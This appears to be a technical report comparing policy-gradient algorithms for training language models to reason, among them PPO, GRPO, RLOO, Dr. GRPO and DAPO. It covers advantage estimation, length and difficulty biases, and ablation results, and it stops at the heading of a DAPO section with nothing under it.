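# How much the choice of policy-gradient optimizer matters in reinforcement learning for reasoning: the ablation evidence on PPO, GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE-style methods

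## How reinforcement learning for reasoning works, and where the optimizers differ

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that the actions that earned reward become more likely. To teach a language model to reason, developers have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known solution or a coding task with tests. Each attempt earns a score, called a *verifiable reward*, which is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. An algorithm then uses the scores to update the model's weights. Dozens of these algorithms now exist, including PPO, GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, and it is not obvious how much the choice among them matters when the model, problems and reward stay the same.

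In this report, *optimizer* means a policy-gradient algorithm. In deep learning, the word more often refers to AdamW, the separate numerical routine that uses the gradient to update the weights, which most comparisons hold fixed. The optimizer at the center of the debate, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), appeared in February 2024 but became popular with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Many variants followed. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether they change the gradient estimate, the objective, or the efficiency of training.

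Most published comparisons use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their benchmark scores are useful for ranking optimizers but don't indicate what the strongest current systems can do.

### One training step

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token and draws one. Seen this way the model is a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. A training step goes as follows:

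1. Draw a batch of problems, or prompts. For each prompt, sample several complete responses from the current policy. One response is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*.
2. Run the checker on every rollout and record the reward.
3. Convert the rewards into *advantages*. An advantage measures how much better a rollout, or a single token in it, did than some baseline.
4. Change the weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Then sample fresh rollouts from the updated policy.

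*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, sampled 64 rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens for each question and made one update per round of sampling. The reward came from a trained scoring model, not directly from a checker. Reasoning models now write much longer answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives lengths of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, which makes sampling a serious bottleneck.

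The optimizers share this loop. They differ mainly in how they compute advantages and how much they allow one batch of rollouts to change the weights.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

The oldest method in the family, REINFORCE, goes back to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. It raises the expected reward $J$ by following the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

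where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout and $R(y)$ its reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely, and REINFORCE steps along it in proportion to the reward. The checker can be any program at all, since the gradient passes only through the model's own probabilities. And because the log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, every token in the rollout gets the same push, whether it was the decisive step of a proof or a comma.

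In practice an average over a handful of rollouts stands in for the expectation, and that estimate is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer contributes nothing, while a right answer pushes its own tokens up however easy the problem was. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ and use $R(y) - b$ in place of $R(y)$. This leaves the average update unchanged for any $b$ that does not depend on the rollout $y$:

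$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible rollouts always sum to 1, so no change to the weights can raise them all. If every rollout receives the same reward, the expected policy gradient is therefore zero.

A toy policy with a single weight shows how a baseline affects the noise in the updates. The policy succeeds with probability $p = 1/4$, where $p$ is a logistic function of the weight. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p = 0.75$ for a success and $-p = -0.25$ for a failure. Without a baseline, a success produces an update of 0.75 and a failure an update of 0, which averages to 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a success produces 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a failure (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from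 0.105 to 0.047 because failures now produce an update too. A baseline usually reduces the variance, but in this example a baseline equal to the success rate increases it once the policy succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

The difference $R(y)-b$ is the simplest estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's default behavior. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, so each optimizer has to estimate it.

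### PPO: a clipped update and a critic

REINFORCE uses each batch of rollouts for one update. Sampling is expensive, so it would be convenient to take several gradient steps on the same batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the *importance ratio*, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

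$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio equals 1 at the first step and drifts from there. To keep it from drifting too far, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize a clipped objective:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

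where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, updates push the probability up until it reaches 0.12, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 0.08. The clip acts in these two situations only. When a good token has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the full gradient pulls the token back.

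The value of clipping depends on how far the policy moves between sampling and updating. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while a tighter clip averaged 0.76 and a looser one 0.70. Penalties on policy change, the main alternative, scored between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because the policy ended training on one task far worse than it began.

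For language models, however, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that removing the clip from PPO did not meaningfully change learning. They trained models based on Llama-7B with a reward model of human preferences, and the clip had been active less than 5% of the time before they removed it. They attribute this to pretraining. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each position, so updates stay small, whereas the robot policies started from random weights. With a single update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect.

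PPO's other distinctive part is its baseline. A second network, the *critic* or value model, takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for that prediction just before token $t$. The change in the prediction across one token is a rough measure of how much the token helped:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero everywhere but at the last token (leaving aside any penalty terms), and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards that language-model training normally sets to 1. If the critic's forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.5 after a good algebraic step, $\delta_t$ is +0.2. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes over the current and all later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 (times $\gamma$) at each position:

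$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just the token's own $\delta_t$, which has little noise but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, with $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum becomes $R - V(s_t)$, the actual outcome minus the critic's prediction. This estimate is noisier, but it is unbiased even when the critic is poor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives 0.95 as a common starting value for $\lambda$.

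With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has little direct effect on tokens far from the end of a long response. It enters the advantage of a token 100 positions before the end with weight $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006, so nearly all of that token's signal comes from the critic's predictions. Ahmadian and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 and found that the reward fell with every reduction in $\lambda$. At the best setting, 1, the critic serves only as a baseline. Their rewards came from human preferences rather than checked answers, but the reasoning about strong starting models applies to both.

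### GRPO and RLOO: the group as baseline

A critic is a burden. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping it: it is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train predictions that are accurate at every token. GRPO does without the critic and compares each rollout with the rest of its group. For rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ the advantage is

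$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

and every token of rollout $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped term, averaged over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each rollout and then over the group, with a penalty at the end:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{G\,|y_i|}\right].$$

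The penalty $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a reference copy of the model with fixed weights. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes have since dropped the penalty. Unlike PPO, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so a wrong step in an answer that ends up correct gets as much credit as the rest of the answer.

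REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, also uses the group, but the baseline for a rollout is the mean reward of the *other* rollouts:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

Leaving out rollout $i$ keeps the baseline independent of the answer being scored, so the baseline term in the gradient averages to zero. The estimator does not divide by a standard deviation, and it uses no importance ratio or clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to preference training and treated the entire response as a single action, arguing that a partial response has no true reward.

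### Eight rollouts, two correct

Suppose a policy attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

If two of eight rollouts are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.75 and −0.25. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other seven rollouts, so a correct rollout gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and an incorrect one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. The RLOO values are 8/7 of the mean-centered ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this factor is always $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size.

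Under all three rules, a correct rollout has three times the weight of an incorrect one, with the opposite sign. For this one prompt, the rules therefore update the model in the same direction and differ only in scale, which a change of learning rate could offset. Any real difference must come from how they weight prompts relative to each other. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of correct answers. Its last two columns give the total push toward the correct rollouts, which is their share of the group times their advantage (for two correct under GRPO, 2/8 × 1.73 = 0.43).

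| Correct out of 8 | GRPO, right / wrong | Mean-centered, right / wrong | RLOO, right / wrong | Push, GRPO | Push, mean-centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +1.00 / −0.14 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +0.86 / −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.57 / −0.57 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none | none | 0 | 0 |

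Bay and Yearick show that the pattern is exact for right-or-wrong rewards. The push equals the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ under GRPO, and $\sigma^2$ without the division by $\sigma$. Under GRPO, a prompt with equal numbers of right and wrong answers pushes about 1.5 times as hard as a prompt with one success in eight. Under mean-centering or RLOO, it pushes about 2.3 times as hard. A larger share of the update therefore comes from very hard and very easy problems under GRPO than under the other two, which critics call a difficulty bias.

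They estimate that this shift is modest at ordinary group sizes. They simulated training with groups of eight, starting from Llama-3.1-8B's measured success rates on the 215,608 problems in Big-Math. Problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% without the division. With very large groups, the gap widens to 24.7% against 13.9%. The simulation gave each problem its own single weight, so nothing learned on one problem could carry over to another. It is therefore good evidence of how the gradient is distributed across problems, but it doesn't show what a language model would gain from the shift.

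The case in the bottom row of the table, where rollouts are all correct or all wrong, matters more for compute. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts has this outcome with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On Big-Math, that comes to 44% of prompts with groups of eight and still 17% with groups of 64.

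### Where the variants differ

Nearly every optimizer proposed since DeepSeek-R1 is a combination of choices about five parts.

- The baseline can be a critic's prediction, the group mean, the mean of the other rollouts, or an average over a larger batch.
- Normalization means dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or by nothing.
- Loss aggregation is the rule for averaging over tokens: per response, over all tokens together, or with a fixed divisor.
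- Clipping is symmetric in PPO and GRPO. DAPO raises only the upper limit, GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response, and CISPO caps the ratio but lets every token keep its gradient.
- The choice of prompts covers which problems enter a batch, and whether the trainer throws out groups in which all rollouts agree and samples replacements, as DAPO does.

Loss aggregation determines how much each token contributes to the update. Suppose two rollouts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000, have advantages of the same size. GRPO averages within each response first, so the two rollouts count equally and each token in the short one has four times the weight of a token in the long one. DAPO averages over all 5,000 tokens at once, so every token counts equally and the long rollout supplies 80% of the update. Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes two divisions from GRPO, divides by a constant such as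 the maximum length. Tokens then also count equally, but a token's weight no longer depends on how long the other rollouts in the batch are. Critics of per-response averaging object that it penalizes long wrong answers too lightly, because the penalty is divided among more tokens.

The methods look closely related when compared side by side. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a survey of the first papers after DeepSeek-R1, concludes that GRPO is not a special algorithm and that decisions about batching and infrastructure often matter more than small algorithmic details. That is a practitioner's judgment, and it cannot be settled from the formulas alone, because small differences per step can accumulate over thousands of steps or cancel out.

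### Measuring the result: mean@k and pass@k

Comparisons of optimizers usually report accuracy on mathematics contests, and the test sets are small. The American contest AIME had 30 problems in 2024, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Models sample their answers at random, so a score based on one attempt per problem is noisy. In the worst case, where the model solves each of the 30 problems with probability one half, the standard error is about 9 points. Evaluators therefore often report *mean@k*, the average accuracy over $k$ sampled answers per problem. With $k = 32$, the standard error in the same worst case falls to 1.6 points. Mean@k still estimates the chance that a single answer is right, and it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

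*Pass@k* is a different quantity, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The gap between the two can be large. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported that their Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Drawing exactly $k$ samples and checking whether any passes gives a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute for each problem

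$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With eight samples, two of them correct, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. The tempting shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 0.68 for the same data, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. They also found that the best sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, rises with $k$: for one of their models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Two optimizers are comparable on pass@k only at matched sampling settings, or with each at its own best.

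Mean@k and pass@k can change differently during training, so one optimizer can score higher than another on mean@k but lower on pass@k. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over $K$ answers but not pass@K. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this as a sign that training made correct answers more frequent without adding new abilities.

### Three designs for comparing optimizers

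The simplest way to compare optimizers is to train the same base model on the same data with the same reward, once each with PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and compare the final scores. This shows which full recipe works best in that setting, but not which component is responsible, since DAPO differs from GRPO in several ways. The result also depends on tuning. If the learning rate and group size come from earlier work with GRPO, the comparison favors GRPO.

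Papers that propose a new recipe tend to start from a baseline, add one modification at a time, and report the score after each. The final score is informative, but the gain credited to each modification is less informative because it depends on the order in which they were added. Suppose two modifications fix the same problem, and the baseline scores 40, either modification alone scores 48, and both together score 50. Whichever is added first appears to be worth 8 points and the other 2.

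In a leave-one-out ablation, researchers revert one component of the complete recipe at a time and retrain. (The method is unrelated to RLOO's leave-one-out baseline.) This measures how much the full recipe depends on each component given all the others. In the invented example, removing either modification alone would lower the score by only 2 points, but removing both would lower it by 10. A small leave-one-out effect can therefore mean that a component is useless or that something else in the recipe makes up for its absence.

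Chance affects all three designs. To compare clipping with its alternatives, the robot-task study by Schulman and colleagues averaged results over 21 runs per setting and searched over the main parameter of each variant. Training runs with language models cost far more, so they are rarely repeated with different seeds. A rule of thumb from Interconnects is that unless a method beats its baseline by roughly a factor of two, the gain is more likely due to tuning or some other confounder. This is a sound warning about gains of two or three points from single runs, but it can't be applied literally when the baseline scores above 50%, because no method could double that score.

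The horizontal axis also needs scrutiny, because the amount of work in a training step depends on the recipe's batch size, gradient steps per batch and number of discarded rollouts. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, the rule modeled on DAPO improved results on the hardest problems in the fewest steps, but it required 3.5-fold oversampling. It is the clear winner when results are plotted against steps, but only a plot against rollouts would account for the groups it discarded.

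## Dr. GRPO: removing two divisions from GRPO

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes two divisions from GRPO, one by the length of each response and one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Neither belongs in the gradient of expected reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the change after examining R1-Zero, a precursor of R1 that DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. The paper argued that GRPO itself may account for part of this growth, which many researchers had read as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

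### Length bias

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so each token is weighted by the response's advantage divided by the response's length. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two correct, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The weight per token is −0.0029 if the answer is 200 tokens long, but only a tenth of that, −0.00029, if it is 2,000 tokens long. A correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, so the weight per token is 0.0087 at 200 tokens and 0.00087 at 2,000.

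Suppose the policy is partway through a failing attempt and can either answer now or continue for several more pages. Either way, the answer will be wrong and the reward will be 0, but the update lowers the probability of stopping about ten times as strongly as the probability of continuing. The policy therefore shifts toward longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the update favors shorter ones. The combined effect is hard to predict from the formula because the policy has no advance information about which of its answers will be right.

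The lengths of R1-Zero's answers fit the theory only partly. On 500 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, Liu and colleagues found that the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 characters in the base model to 8,206 in R1-Zero. Correct answers also grew about eightfold, from 621 characters to 4,965. The bias favors short correct answers, so either the longer reasoning was useful or the pressure to lengthen wrong answers lengthened correct ones too. Wrong answers would be longer even without the bias, because harder questions need more work and produce more errors.

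### Difficulty bias

The other division, by the group's standard deviation, gives very easy and very hard prompts more relative weight, which is the difficulty bias described earlier. Normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues point out that trainers usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, which scales every prompt by the same number. GRPO computes it separately for each prompt, so the scaling varies.

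### The corrected objective

Without the two divisions, the objective is

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right],\qquad A_i=R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

Here $L$ is a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the policy may generate. It only rescales the update, as the learning rate does. With $L = 3{,}000$, each token of a wrong answer in the example receives −0.25 / 3,000, or about −0.00008, whether the answer has 200 tokens or 2,000.

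Both removals follow from the REINFORCE gradient. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient is also a sum over tokens, with no division by length. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but dividing by the group's standard deviation changes it. Without the two divisions, GRPO combines RLOO's advantage, up to a constant factor, with PPO's clipping. Liu and colleagues also drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That penalty discourages text unlike what a learned reward model was trained to judge, which isn't a concern when a program checks the answers.

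*VL Norm* (2025) reports measurements in which the variance of a response's gradient grows roughly in proportion to the response's length. Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor does not offset this growth, so updates become noisier as responses lengthen during training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes Dr. GRPO as accepting more variance in exchange for less bias. Being unbiased is a reason to use the method, but it does not guarantee better results in a finite training run.

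### The comparison with GRPO

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with each optimizer. Both runs used questions from the MATH training set, the same prompt template, and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the models during training on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

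The runs differed in response length. Under both optimizers, length rose at first, together with the training reward. Once the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On the benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers. Accuracy did not change comparably, and Liu and colleagues claim only that Dr. GRPO maintains reasoning performance while using fewer tokens. A second comparison, on a Llama-3.2-3B base model, showed the same pattern. GRPO increased both accuracy and response length, and Dr. GRPO limited the increase in length.

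This is good evidence that GRPO's normalization can lengthen answers without making them better. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because the comparison consists of training curves, without a table of final scores for the two optimizers or a stated spread across seeds. A difference of a point or two in either direction could easily go unnoticed. The length result matches what the per-response division should cause, but the experiment removes both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

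The paper's best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024 (13 of 30 problems) for a 7B model trained with Dr. GRPO, is weak evidence about the optimizer because there is no matching GRPO run. Averaged over all five benchmarks, this model scored 51.4%, compared with 48.0% for PRIME-Zero-7B, which was trained with a different recipe. Without AIME, PRIME-Zero-7B leads by 55.9% to 53.5%. The paper also examines base models and prompt templates, which influence such scores separately.

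### The same division in PPO code

Liu and colleagues inspected the PPO loss in five open-source projects and found that all five divide by response length, which introduces the length bias even though PPO's formula has no such division. Three of the projects, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, are general training libraries. The other two, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, are attempts to reproduce R1-Zero.

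The mismatch between formula and code predates GRPO. The Dr. GRPO paper suggests that it may have come from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same line of code gives tokens in short responses more weight than tokens in long ones.

SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both reported that responses grew longer under PPO. Their PPO implementations departed from the published formula and had the same length bias as GRPO, so this growth isn't evidence against length bias as a cause. The shared bias also complicates comparisons between optimizers. A run labeled PPO and a run labeled GRPO may average the loss in the same way, and comparing them then tests the critic against the group baseline but not the effect of loss aggregation.

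### One standard deviation, three methods

The pushes of $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ in the earlier table follow from an identity that Bay and Yearick prove for rewards of 0 or 1. Let $q$ be the fraction of a group's rollouts that are correct, so that the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Each rollout has a gradient of its log-probability. Let $u$ be the average of these gradients over the correct rollouts and $v$ the average over the wrong ones. GRPO's advantage is $(1-q)/\sigma$ for a correct rollout and $-q/\sigma$ for a wrong one. Weighting each side by its share of the group gives the update

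$$q\cdot\frac{1-q}{\sigma}\,u-(1-q)\cdot\frac{q}{\sigma}\,v=\frac{q(1-q)}{\sigma}\,(u-v)=\sigma\,(u-v),$$

because $q(1-q)$ is $\sigma^2$. This is the *group-standard-deviation identity*. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its update is $\sigma^2(u-v)$. DAPO keeps GRPO's factor $\sigma$ but replaces the groups in which $\sigma$ is zero. In this respect the three methods differ only in how they treat $\sigma$.

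The identity holds for a policy with any number of weights, but it describes a single update on fresh rollouts and ignores clipping and length normalization. It therefore covers only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes and one of the several changes in DAPO.

In the limit of very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate $p$ over prompts, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. GRPO therefore gives a small gain in success rate 2.3 times as much weight on a problem solved 5% or 95% of the time as on one solved half the time.

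Ordinary group sizes weaken the effect. With eight rollouts, a problem with a 5% success rate yields no correct answer in about two thirds of groups, and its average gradient is only 54% of what it would be with a large group. This is why the simulation described earlier found only a modest shift of the gradient toward extreme prompts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives a related bound. With binary rewards and at most 16 rollouts, a group containing both correct and incorrect answers has a standard deviation between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about two at most.

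In the simulation, the quarter of prompts that began as the hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO, so someone who cares most about hard problems might want to keep the extra weight. However, $\sigma^2$ is never more than half of $\sigma$, so Dr. GRPO also takes shorter steps unless a higher learning rate compensates, and some of the gap may only reflect slower training. Language-model training usually uses AdamW, which largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size.

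The effect is similarly limited outside language models. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* compares GRPO with and without the division on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. In all settings but one, average scores differed by at most 0.003 at every batch size. The exception was a version of the pendulum task, where GRPO did worse with the division. There, the division gave start states whose outcomes barely varied as much weight as those with the most left to learn.

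### Later tests on language models

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran one of the few independent comparisons with more than one seed. Hou trained OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for 80 steps per run. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% on one seed, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% on two seeds. Dr. GRPO's leads of 0.3 and 1.8 points are about the size of the difference between seeds. Across four variants, including one that replaced only the length division with a constant, two-seed averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, with Dr. GRPO highest. These results weakly favor Dr. GRPO, but they are a poor test of length bias because answers in Hou's longer standard run averaged only 106 to 136 tokens. The ScaleRL project had already tested normalization with far more compute in 2025.

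*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism more directly by removing wrong answers from training. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When the model trained only on its own correct answers, correct and wrong answers stayed at similar lengths. The number of wrong answers fell during training in both cases, so the explanation can't simply be that only hard puzzles were left. The experiment suggests that training on wrong answers causes the growth in length, but removing them changes far more than the length division.

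GRPO's length bias could also distort conclusions from experiments on other subjects. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B reasoning model on only its correct or only its wrong answers, and found that training on wrong answers alone worked surprisingly well. But when they cut the answer limit from 32,768 tokens to 8,192, the model trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 points on AIME 2024, while the model trained on correct answers lost 3.8. Length bias would explain the larger drop, since training on wrong answers should make wrong answers longer.

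Mu and colleagues repeated both runs with the length bias removed. The losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points, almost the same as before, so the bias was not the main reason for the difference. None of the eight scores moved by more than 1.8 points, and seven fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the trends held, which is fair for the effect of the answer limit. On AIME 2024 with the full limit, though, training on wrong answers went from leading by 0.9 points to trailing by 0.5. Neither gap is large enough to rank the two methods from single training runs.

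### Balanced Aggregation and the opposite problem

Giving every token equal weight creates a different imbalance. If a group has two correct answers of 500 tokens each and six wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each, GRPO's per-response average gives the upward and downward pushes equal total weight, since 2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58. Under an average over all tokens, the wrong answers get twice the total weight because they are twice as long. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) had already raised this objection to DAPO. In *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), Huang, Zeng and colleagues call the problem *sign-length coupling* and attribute it to both DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the group's token count, but this doesn't change the relative weights within a group.

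They use "bias" in a different sense from Liu and colleagues. The exact policy gradient sums over all tokens, so the extra weight on long wrong answers is part of the correct expected update. They object that this imbalance makes training less stable in practice. Their method averages over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers in its set. In the example, this gives the correct and wrong answers equal weight again, while long answers still count for more than short ones in the same set.

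Huang and colleagues tested the three rules inside DAPO, keeping its clipping, sampling and standard-deviation division fixed. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six benchmarks, first at the best checkpoint and then at the last step.

| Model and training data | Per response | All tokens | Balanced |
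|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

At their best checkpoints, the three rules are nearly tied, with averages over the four settings between 41.9% and 42.2%. The gaps are wider at the last step, with balanced averaging at 40.2%, per-response averaging at 39.3% and averaging over all tokens at 38.4%. Balanced averaging finishes first in three settings, but in two of those it leads by only 0.3 points. Most of its advantage over per-response averaging comes from two settings, Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris. Without repeated seeds, these results are not enough to support the claim of a consistent improvement.

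Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to response length. In their account, giving each response equal weight hurts Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its answers vary widely in length, while averaging over all tokens hurts Qwen3-1.7B because it has a larger gap between the lengths of its wrong and correct answers. The final scores support this explanation for Qwen3-1.7B, where per-response averaging beats token averaging on both datasets. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are mixed, with token averaging 1.2 points ahead on Polaris and 0.8 points behind on DAPO-17k.

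The training loss also drifts well above zero under token averaging and stays near zero under the other two rules. When the importance ratios are close to 1, the loss is the negative of the token-weighted average advantage, so it is positive whenever wrong answers are longer than correct ones. The drift therefore confirms that wrong answers were longer, but it isn't separate evidence of harm.

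## DAPO: changes added to GRPO one at a time

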